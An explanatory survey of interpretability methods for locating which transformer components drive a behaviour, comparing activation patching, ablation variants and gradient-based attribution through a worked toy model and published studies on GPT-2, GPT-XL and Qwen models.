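# Disagreement among methods for locating the components behind a language model's behaviour

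## What it means to locate a behaviour, and how each method scores a component

In neural network research, localization means identifying which parts of a trained model are responsible for a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a model does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers have two main ways to locate a behaviour in a language model. They can change the value that a part produces while the model is running and observe the effect on the output, or they can use gradients, the slopes also used to train the model, to estimate that effect without making the change.

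*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. It defines a behaviour by the dataset that exhibits it, because a part's role on a narrow set of prompts can be very different from its role on others.

Different methods can pick out different components for the same behaviour in the same model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found little agreement in the literature on how to prepare the prompts or measure the output, and *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reports a similar lack of consensus on how to remove a component. Such disagreement matters most when somebody wants to act on the answer, for instance by editing the weights that seem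 to hold a false fact, or by arguing that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a small set of parameters separable from the rest. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, because one of them measures badly, or because more than one answer is right. Telling which of these is the case requires knowing what each method does.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each input token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because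 it does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently. Many of these studies use GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. The MLP block consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

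*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first is a direct input to the second. The analyst decides what counts as a node, such as a layer, a head or a neuron, often at one token position, and that decision fixes how fine-grained the answer can be. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to be responsible for a behaviour.

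The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can replace one component's contribution and leave the others at that point unchanged. Later components then compute their outputs from the altered stream. The measured effect of the replacement therefore combines the change in what the component writes directly to the output with the resulting changes in later components. Researchers can separate the two by intervening on edges or whole paths through the model's computational graph, but there are many more of these to test than there are components.

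### A task, a pair of prompts and a metric

One small grammatical task recurs throughout this literature. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence containing two names, one of which appears twice, and has to supply the name that appears once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the following pair of prompts:

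- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary".
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which it should complete with "John".

A clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, here the answer "Mary", and a corrupted prompt is a matched version altered so that the model no longer gives that answer. Experiments on IOI usually summarize the output with the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. Zhang and Nanda rescale the difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1, so a component can be said to recover, for instance, 40% of the behaviour.

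The choice of pair limits what an experiment can find. Both sentences are in English, call for a name, and mention John before Mary, so components that handle only these facts have nearly the same values in both runs and score close to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these two prompts will find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but will miss any that handle political leaders in general or the fact that the answer is a country.

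Nanda points out that when the metric is logit difference, an intervention that merely breaks the model can seem to recover half the behaviour. With a symmetrical pair like the one above, the logit difference runs from a negative value −x in the corrupted run to +x in the clean run. Setting every logit to zero gives a difference of 0, which is halfway between them.

### Activation patching in two directions

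Activation patching means replacing a component's activation, the value it outputs, with the activation it had in another run. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the metric. In a third run, also on the corrupted prompt, the experimenter replaces one component's activation with its stored clean value, and the rest of the run continues with that value. The change in the metric between the second and third runs is that component's score. Repeating the third run for every head, or every neuron, gives each one a score.

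Denoising inserts a clean value into the corrupted run. It tests sufficiency, meaning whether that one value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising works in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted value into the clean run. It tests necessity, because a component matters here only if the behaviour degrades without its clean value.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run as mirror images. Suppose components X and Y feed a third, which works only when both have their clean values (an AND gate). Restoring X alone achieves nothing, because Y is still corrupted, whereas corrupting X alone breaks the behaviour. If either clean value is enough (an OR gate), restoring X alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting X alone does no harm, because Y is still clean.

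Restoring clean values can identify a component as sufficient even when it could not do the task by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Inserting corrupted values shows that the head, the neuron and the word embeddings are all necessary. Restoring clean values identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the results of the upstream computation and nothing else needs repairing once that activation is restored.

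### Ablation

In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution from a run and checks whether the behaviour degrades. The variants differ in what replaces the component's activation. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input. Inserting corrupted values into a clean run is therefore a form of resample ablation. Some researchers add random noise instead.

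Wang and colleagues moved away from zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average activation as a constant offset. Removing that offset can cause damage unrelated to the task. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. If a head always outputs some name, averaging its output over many sentences erases which name it is but preserves the fact that it is a name.

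The researcher must then choose a reference set to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences built from the same templates as the IOI sentences, but with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved that useful information.

All these variants test necessity, but they affect different parts of a component's contribution. Zero ablation removes all of it, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation leaves that constant part in place, and resample ablation changes only what differs between two particular inputs.

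### Gradient estimates

Exact patching is slow because each component needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed as a shortcut, replaces all these runs with a single formula:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope of the metric at the corrupted activation

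When an activation has many numbers, one multiplies element by element and adds up the results. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass, which computes gradients, supplies the slopes for every component at once. Nanda roughly estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

This is a first-order approximation. It measures the slope of the output at one activation and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the other, so the estimate goes wrong when the output curves in between. Taking the slope at the corrupted activation estimates the effect of restoring the clean value. Kramár and colleagues instead take it at the clean activation, which estimates the effect of inserting a corrupted value.

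A well-known difficulty is saturation: once a unit has reached its ceiling, its slope is zero, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that gradient methods can then give an important feature a score of zero. Integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses this by adding up slopes along the whole straight line from a baseline to the actual input. In symbols, the score of feature i is

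(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from one to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to input features, but the same formula works for activations, with the corrupted values as the baseline. Its scores have a property called completeness: they always add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the line.

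### Comparing two selections

Scores are numbers, but claims about location usually take the form of a list, such as "these heads carry out the task". To compare lists, researchers often use the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of items that both lists contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Writing 9.6 for head 6 in layer 9:

- One method selects heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and another selects 9.9, 10.0 and 10.7.
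- They share 2 heads out of 4 distinct ones, so the Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5.

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The analyst must choose a cut-off to turn scores into a list, and moving the cut-off can change the index even when the scores stay the same.

### A worked example with three components

Consider an invented model with three components whose activations A, B and C are single numbers. The output metric is

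M = A + 2·min(B + C, 1)

A adds directly to the output M. B and C feed a unit whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. On the clean prompt, A = 2, B = 2 and C = 1, so A and the unit each contribute 2 and M = 4. On the corrupted prompt, A = 2, B = 0 and C = 0, so M = 2. The behaviour to locate is this gap of 2.

In the table a positive score means that the component's activation, compared with whatever replaces it, raises M.

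| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation in the clean run | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserting corrupted values in the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring clean values in the corrupted run | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate from the corrupted point | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate from the clean point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients along the joint path | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Under zero ablation, only A affects M. Setting A to zero lowers M from 4 to 2. Setting B to zero leaves C = 1, which is enough on its own to reach the ceiling, and setting C to zero leaves B = 2, which is more than enough, so M stays at 4 in both cases.

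When the experimenter inserts corrupted values instead, A also scores zero, because it has the same value on both prompts and the swap changes nothing. B and C still compensate for each other, so every component scores zero. Corrupting B and C together lowers M to 2 and removes the behaviour completely, but an analyst who only corrupted components one at a time would conclude that the behaviour has no location.

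Restoring gives the opposite result. In the corrupted run, where M = 2, restoring either B to 2 or C to 1 raises the sum to the ceiling and M to 4. Each closes the whole gap of 2 alone, so their scores total 4, twice the gap they are supposed to explain.

At the corrupted point, B + C is 0, which is below the ceiling, and M rises by 2 for every unit of B or C. B increases by 2 units between the corrupted and clean prompts and C by 1, so the gradient estimates are 4 and 2. The estimate for C is right, because restoring C alone brings the sum just to the ceiling. The estimate for B is twice the true effect, because the sum reaches the ceiling when B is halfway to its clean value, but the formula applies the same slope to the whole change. At the clean point, the sum is 3 and the output is flat in both B and C, so both estimates are 0. A has a slope of 1 at both points, but its activation is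 the same on both prompts, so its estimate is 0.

Integrated gradients moves all the components together from their corrupted to their clean values. At a fraction α of the path, B = 2α and C = α, so their sum is 3α and reaches the ceiling at α = 1/3. The slope of M with respect to each component is 2 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, which averages to 2/3. Multiplying this average by the distance each component moves gives 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for B and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for C. B scores twice as high as C only because it moves twice as far. The scores add up to the gap of 2, as completeness requires, but they don't predict the effect of replacing one component, since no single replacement in this model changes M by 4/3 or 2/3.

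### Three sources of disagreement

Some of the disagreement in the table arises because the methods measure different things. A is the clearest case, scoring 2 under zero ablation and 0 under every other method in the table. Both scores are correct, because A contributes 2 to the output on either prompt and nothing to the difference between them. Mean ablation over the two prompts would also give A a score of 0, because A's mean value equals its actual value on each prompt. If one analyst reports {A} from zero ablation and another reports {B, C} from restoring clean values, the Jaccard index of their lists is 0, and applying either method more carefully would not make the lists agree.

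Approximation error is a separate issue, measured by comparing each gradient estimate with the effect of the exact intervention it approximates. From the corrupted point, the estimate for restoring B is 4 but the exact effect is 2, an error that running the patch would correct. From the clean point, the estimates and the exact effects of inserting corrupted values one at a time are all 0. The two gradient rows look completely different, yet both are correct for C because they approximate different interventions. The clean-point estimate fails when B and C are corrupted together, since adding the two slopes predicts no change and the actual drop is 2.

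The remaining disagreement comes from redundancy in the model itself, where B and C form an OR gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections as AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, whose inputs sum. They derive that inserting corrupted values recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but misses parts of OR gates. Restoring clean values recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but misses parts of AND gates. In their analysis, gradient estimates of the effect of inserting corrupted values miss OR gates entirely, as in the clean-point row here.

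Removing the ceiling from the example would eliminate every disagreement except the one over A. If the metric were M = A + B + C, with the same activations, then inserting, restoring, both gradient estimates and integrated gradients would all return 0, 2, 1 for A, B and C. Zero ablation would return 2, 2, 1 because it uses a different replacement value.

Real models contain redundancy. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over the task when an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform it. This is more awkward than the redundancy in the example, because the backup's activation changes when the other heads are disabled. Even the simpler kind can produce several valid circuits. Suppose an analyst prunes the invented model by inserting corrupted values one component at a time, leaving each in place if M stays at 4. The analyst can always prune A, since its value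 is the same on both prompts. Testing B before C removes B and makes C necessary, while the reverse order leaves B instead. The circuits {B} and {C} each reproduce the clean output exactly, and their Jaccard index is 0.

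## Two ways of corrupting a prompt and the components each one finds

In the invented model, the two prompts stayed fixed while the method changed. An analyst of a real model also has to decide how to make the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda measured how much that decision matters, in what they believed was the first systematic study of activation patching's settings. They compared two corruptions, several metrics and two ways of treating neighbouring layers. In every experiment they restored clean activations in a corrupted run. They did not test putting corrupted activations into a clean run.

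### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. One of its prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing is activation patching with noise as the corruption. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify it. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. A component's score is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" when the experimenter restores that component's clean activation.

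Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. To separate MLP blocks from attention, they restored ten consecutive layers of one kind at a time, because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. At the last subject token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token. They then edited weights in those layers, but these tracing results don't show whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed.

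They also checked whether the result depended on how they corrupted the prompt. The pattern held when they added noise to one more token and when they drew the noise from other distributions, but none of these corruptions replaced the subject with a different one.

### Swapping the subject

Zhang and Nanda compared this noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of the same length. "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome". They built 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts and used each prompt in a pair as the corrupted version of the other. They then restored the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five adjacent blocks at a time.

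The scores peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak did not stand out with swapping, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swapping peak across window sizes.

Part of this gap may arise because the two corruptions remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous buildings in European capitals, so swapping one for the other misses any component that supplies only those shared facts, whereas noise disturbs them too. The weak peak under swapping therefore weakens the case that the middle layers hold what distinguishes one landmark from another, which matters to anyone trying to locate a particular fact. The middle layers may still be important for recall.

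The importance of the last subject token also depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle ones. With swapping, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so under logit difference the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last one.

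### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring layers in groups also accounts for some of the peak's height. Zhang and Nanda compared the score from restoring a window of MLP blocks all at once with the sum of the scores from restoring each block separately. They corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, as the original tracing work did, and found that the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

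In the invented model's OR gate, restoring B and C together had only half the summed effect of restoring each alone. A joint effect larger than the sum suggests that the layers depend on one another, as in an AND gate. Zhang and Nanda propose that this could happen because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or because the layers jointly perform a computation that none of them can do alone.

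In either case, the score measures the effect of patching the whole window. Meng and colleagues plotted each ten-layer result at a single layer near the middle of its window, so readers can easily mistake it for the effect of that layer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Which attention heads each corruption finds

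Zhang and Nanda tested the IOI task on GPT-2 small with 500 prompts. They corrupted the repeated name (the second "John" in the earlier example) by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as found if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Their third metric, KL divergence, measures how far the model's full output distribution is from the clean run's.

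The table sorts the heads they list by which corruption found them, with the Jaccard index calculated from those lists.

| Metric | Found with both | Only with swapping | Only with noise | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

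The two corruptions give different lists under every metric, though under logit difference the lists differ by only one head. All the heads in the table belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already traced, so the lists differ only in which parts of that circuit pass the threshold. Both corruptions also miss much of the circuit. Its three name-mover heads copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and two of them (9.6 and 10.0) are missing from every list.

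Those two heads appear when the experimenter corrupts different words. Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", either with noise or by substituting two unrelated names. Under logit difference, noise and substitution found the same five heads: all three name movers, plus 10.7 and 11.10, which push against the right answer. The Jaccard index between these five heads and the seven found by swapping the second "John" is 3/9, or 0.33. Under logit difference, the choice of which words to corrupt changed the set of heads found far more than the choice between noise and swapping did.

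The two ways of corrupting the prompt test different things. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name is repeated, so the heads that track the repetition score highly. Replacing the first two names with unrelated ones changes which names are available to copy, so the heads that copy them score highly. An analyst who wants to find the whole circuit needs to run both experiments.

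Noise and swapping sometimes agree less closely under logit difference. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping found five heads and noise found eight, with three in common, for a Jaccard index of 0.3. Earlier work using more elaborate methods had also found four of the five heads that swapping found. By contrast, in a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, both corruptions found heads 3.0 and 3.6 under all three metrics. These heads usually had the largest effects, and earlier work had found that they move the answer into place.

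### Whether noise breaks the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model outside its normal distribution, the range of inputs and internal states it has in ordinary use. The model was not trained on noisy embeddings, so its components may respond to them in ways unrelated to the task.

Zhang and Nanda's first piece of evidence is head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had found helps with IOI by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. With noise, restoring the head's clean activation seemed to make performance worse, so the head received a negative score. Swapping did not produce this result. The head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, and they found that its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

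On clean prompts, the name-mover heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they attend just as strongly to "John", which is now the right answer. With noise, they give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

Divided attention alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism. If noise erases the second name, the model has no information about which name occurs twice, and a working mechanism might well divide its attention between them. Restoring the S-inhibition heads is a better test, because the name movers rely mainly on these heads to steer them away from the repeated name. After a swap, restoring them recovered the full logit difference (1.04, where 1 is the clean run), but after noise it recovered only 0.49. If the missing signal were the whole problem, restoring it should have worked in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also reaches the name movers by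 other routes, and they describe their evidence as tentative.

They recommend swapping wherever a suitable replacement exists and using noise as a fallback. They do not say that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated, and noise does not always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had to add or subtract, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect in particular MLP layers up to four times as sharply as noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. This pattern would not appear if noise generally exaggerated effects.

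Researchers still follow the recommendation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that produce mathematical formulas, avoids both noise and zeros for these reasons. But a patched run can be abnormal even when the prompts are normal, because the patch puts an activation from one sentence into the middle of another. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, cites *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) for the finding that patching can push activations outside their usual range. Some large effects are then spurious, because the patch activates circuits that the model would not otherwise use. The library flags patched activations far from a component's normal values, a check that applies to both swapping and noise.

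### Why probability misses harmful heads

One of the differences in the table has a simpler cause, the choice of metric. Head 11.10 lowers the score of the right answer. Noise and swapping both find it when effects are measured by logit difference, but only noise finds it when they are measured by probability.

After a swap, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. A head counted as found only if it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, which is nearly all of it. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and was not counted. With noise, "Mary" still has a probability of 0.13, so restoring a harmful head can produce a larger drop.

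To confirm this, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Using probability as the metric, they then found neither head 10.7 nor head 11.10, but they still found both using logit difference, which has no lower bound. The metric causes the failure, so choosing a better one fixes it without any change to the model or the prompts.

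*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, avoids probability as a metric for a related reason. A token's probability drops very quickly once it is no longer among the top predictions, so it is a poor measure of partial recovery. Probability's floor at zero matters less when a researcher only wants to find helpful heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, uses probability to find heads that push a model towards the right answer when the examples in its prompt no longer follow a rule.

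### Conflicting examples and the case against patching

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied the effects of corruption itself in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. They gave models several worked examples of a hidden rule but changed one example to follow a different rule. In one task, a question mark stands for an arithmetic operation, and the model has to infer addition from lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14", even though one line uses subtraction. Across two tasks and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58.

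Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two stages. Heads in the early and middle layers take in the conflicting rule, and heads in the late layers then fail to favour the majority. They rejected activation patching as a way to find the late heads because giving an early head its clean activation removes the conflict. The later heads then have nothing to resolve, and the answer improves. The early head therefore gets a high score for conflict resolution, although it does not resolve the conflict.

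They used logit attribution instead, which calculates how much a head's output directly raises or lowers each answer's logit. A head's score is the drop in its support for the right rule over the wrong one when the bad example appears:

score = (clean output − corrupted output) · (output direction of the right rule − output direction of the wrong rule)

The objection is sound for ordinary patching, which measures a component's total effect, including how later components respond to it. Reversing the direction would not help, because inserting a corrupted early activation into a clean run also creates a conflict for the later heads. But an experimenter can patch only the direct path from a head to the output and leave all later components unchanged. This gives essentially the same number as the formula, apart from a rescaling step the model applies before computing logits. The objection therefore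 supports measuring direct effects instead of total effects, but it does not rule out patching.

Direct effects cannot show whether a late head supports the wrong rule because it fails to weigh the evidence or only because earlier heads passed it bad information. When Jiao and colleagues disabled the early heads they had identified, the scores of some of the top late heads fell, so those scores depend partly on the early heads. The method also favours late layers, since early heads tend to act through later ones and write little directly to the output. High scores in the late layers are therefore weaker evidence for a two-stage account than they appear.

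Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that logit attribution does not establish cause, and they tested the late heads by ablation. Disabling five to ten of them improved performance on corrupted prompts by 0.9% to 10.3%, depending on the model and the number of heads, whereas disabling random heads made it worse. Disabling the early heads improved it by up to 11.1%. This is good evidence that both groups contribute to the errors, but ablation, like patching, measures total effects. Removing a head that takes in the conflict also keeps the conflict from reaching the later heads, so ablation cannot show which group resolves it. Jiao and colleagues rejected patching because of this same weakness.

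## Zero ablation and resampling applied to the same neurons

The choice of replacement value can determine whether an ablation has any effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied zero ablation and resample ablation to the same 12 neurons and got opposite results.

Yavuz followed up a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz tested similar groups of neurons in smaller models, rather than Goodfire's 18, to find out how much can be concluded from such a result.

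### Twelve neurons with nearly constant activations

The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The margin is the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons for their effect on this margin when zeroed, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

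Yavuz then gave the same 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin changed by at most 1%. The effect was about the same whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, and using the neurons' average values over other questions had no larger effect.

The neurons' activations are almost the same on every question. A neuron's activation typically differed by 0.12 from its average on the other questions, compared with a typical magnitude of 2.53. Resampling therefore changes an activation by about 5% of its size, whereas zeroing removes all of it. As with component A in the invented model, both measurements are correct. The answer depends on the signal from these neurons, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about Paris or Stockholm.

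A constant signal cannot directly favour the right letter, because it would push towards the same letter on every question. Yet one neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the options. The neuron must therefore act through later parts of the model, perhaps by strengthening whichever option they already favour.

The group had passed three checks that researchers commonly rely on:

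- Random neurons had almost no effect.
- Adding up the neurons' individual effects predicted the effect of every subset almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).
- The effects carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%.

None of these checks can distinguish a constant from information about the question. A group will beat random neurons if it matters for any reason, and the effects of constants can add up like any others. A constant would also be expected to transfer to new questions, since it is present on all of them. The selection method made this outcome more likely, because zeroing most changes neurons with large activations, whether or not those activations vary.

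Larger models contain more extreme cases. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations that were thousands of times larger than the median and had nearly the same values on every input. Setting four of them to zero in Meta's LLaMA2-7B reduced its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zero ablation alone would therefore rank these activations among the most important in the model for almost any task.

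Whether or not zero ablation is used, a group of components can matter more than a random set without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating a matched random set. But with one of their two extraction methods, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results but reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so zero ablation does not explain the lack of specificity.

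### Neurons that carry information about the question

Yavuz's second study used questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then Scar. For each of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, Yavuz kept only the questions where the model could answer both the full question and each of its two steps.

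For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was given only the first step (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks the bridge above the right answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz measured them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
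| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely needed to flip the answer. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it. As with B and C in the invented model, an analyst could report either subset as the one that changes the answer.

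Disjoint subsets can each cause a flip even if the model has no backup mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up here too, and the full group typically moved the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times the amount needed for a flip, so two separate parts of a group can sometimes each move it far enough. This would also explain why such subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a starting margin below 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions.

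Zeroing and resampling can also agree. Yavuz selected a second group of 12 neurons for each question by the effect of zeroing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing this group lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and resampling from another question lowered it by 1.37 times. Both intervals are wide (0.88 to 2.89 and 0.72 to 2.70), but these neurons are sensitive to values from another question, unlike the capital-city neurons. The disagreement in the first study therefore depends on which neurons are involved.

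The resampling result is also ambiguous. When Yavuz patched the first group with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which does not require the matching bridge. But patching from the matching first step also raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1, so the neurons do more than support the right answer.

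This preprint has a single author and covers models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, with at most 11 questions per model in the second study. Yavuz drew only one random group per question and chose candidates mainly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. These limits affect the first study's main finding less than the counts in the table, because that finding comes from directly comparing two replacements in the same neurons, and the selection procedure gave the same pattern on ten new questions.

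### Choosing the replacement by optimization

Li and Janson propose a rule for choosing the replacement value, which they call optimal ablation. It sets a component to the constant that keeps the ablated model's output closest, on average, to the full model's output:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is an input from the task, M(X) is the full model's output, M(X; a) is its output when the component is fixed at a, and L measures the loss from the difference between the two outputs. The component's importance is the loss that remains at a*. No formula gives a*, so the search for it starts from the component's mean and uses gradient descent.

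They defend this method by arguing that ablation should measure how well the model could have done without the component. A replacement can do harm by deleting information the model needed or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. They argue that only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance.

The invented model illustrates spoofing. B is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so its mean is 1. Fixing B at 1 leaves the clean output at 4 but raises the corrupted output from 2 to 4, because it adds a signal that the corrupted prompt did not contain. Fixing B at 0 changes neither output. Mean ablation would therefore give B a positive score even though the model can do equally well without information from B.

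Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so their expected loss can at best equal this minimum. Resampling draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Because none of these replacements gives the model any information about the current input, Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing and regard optimal ablation as the canonical way to measure importance.

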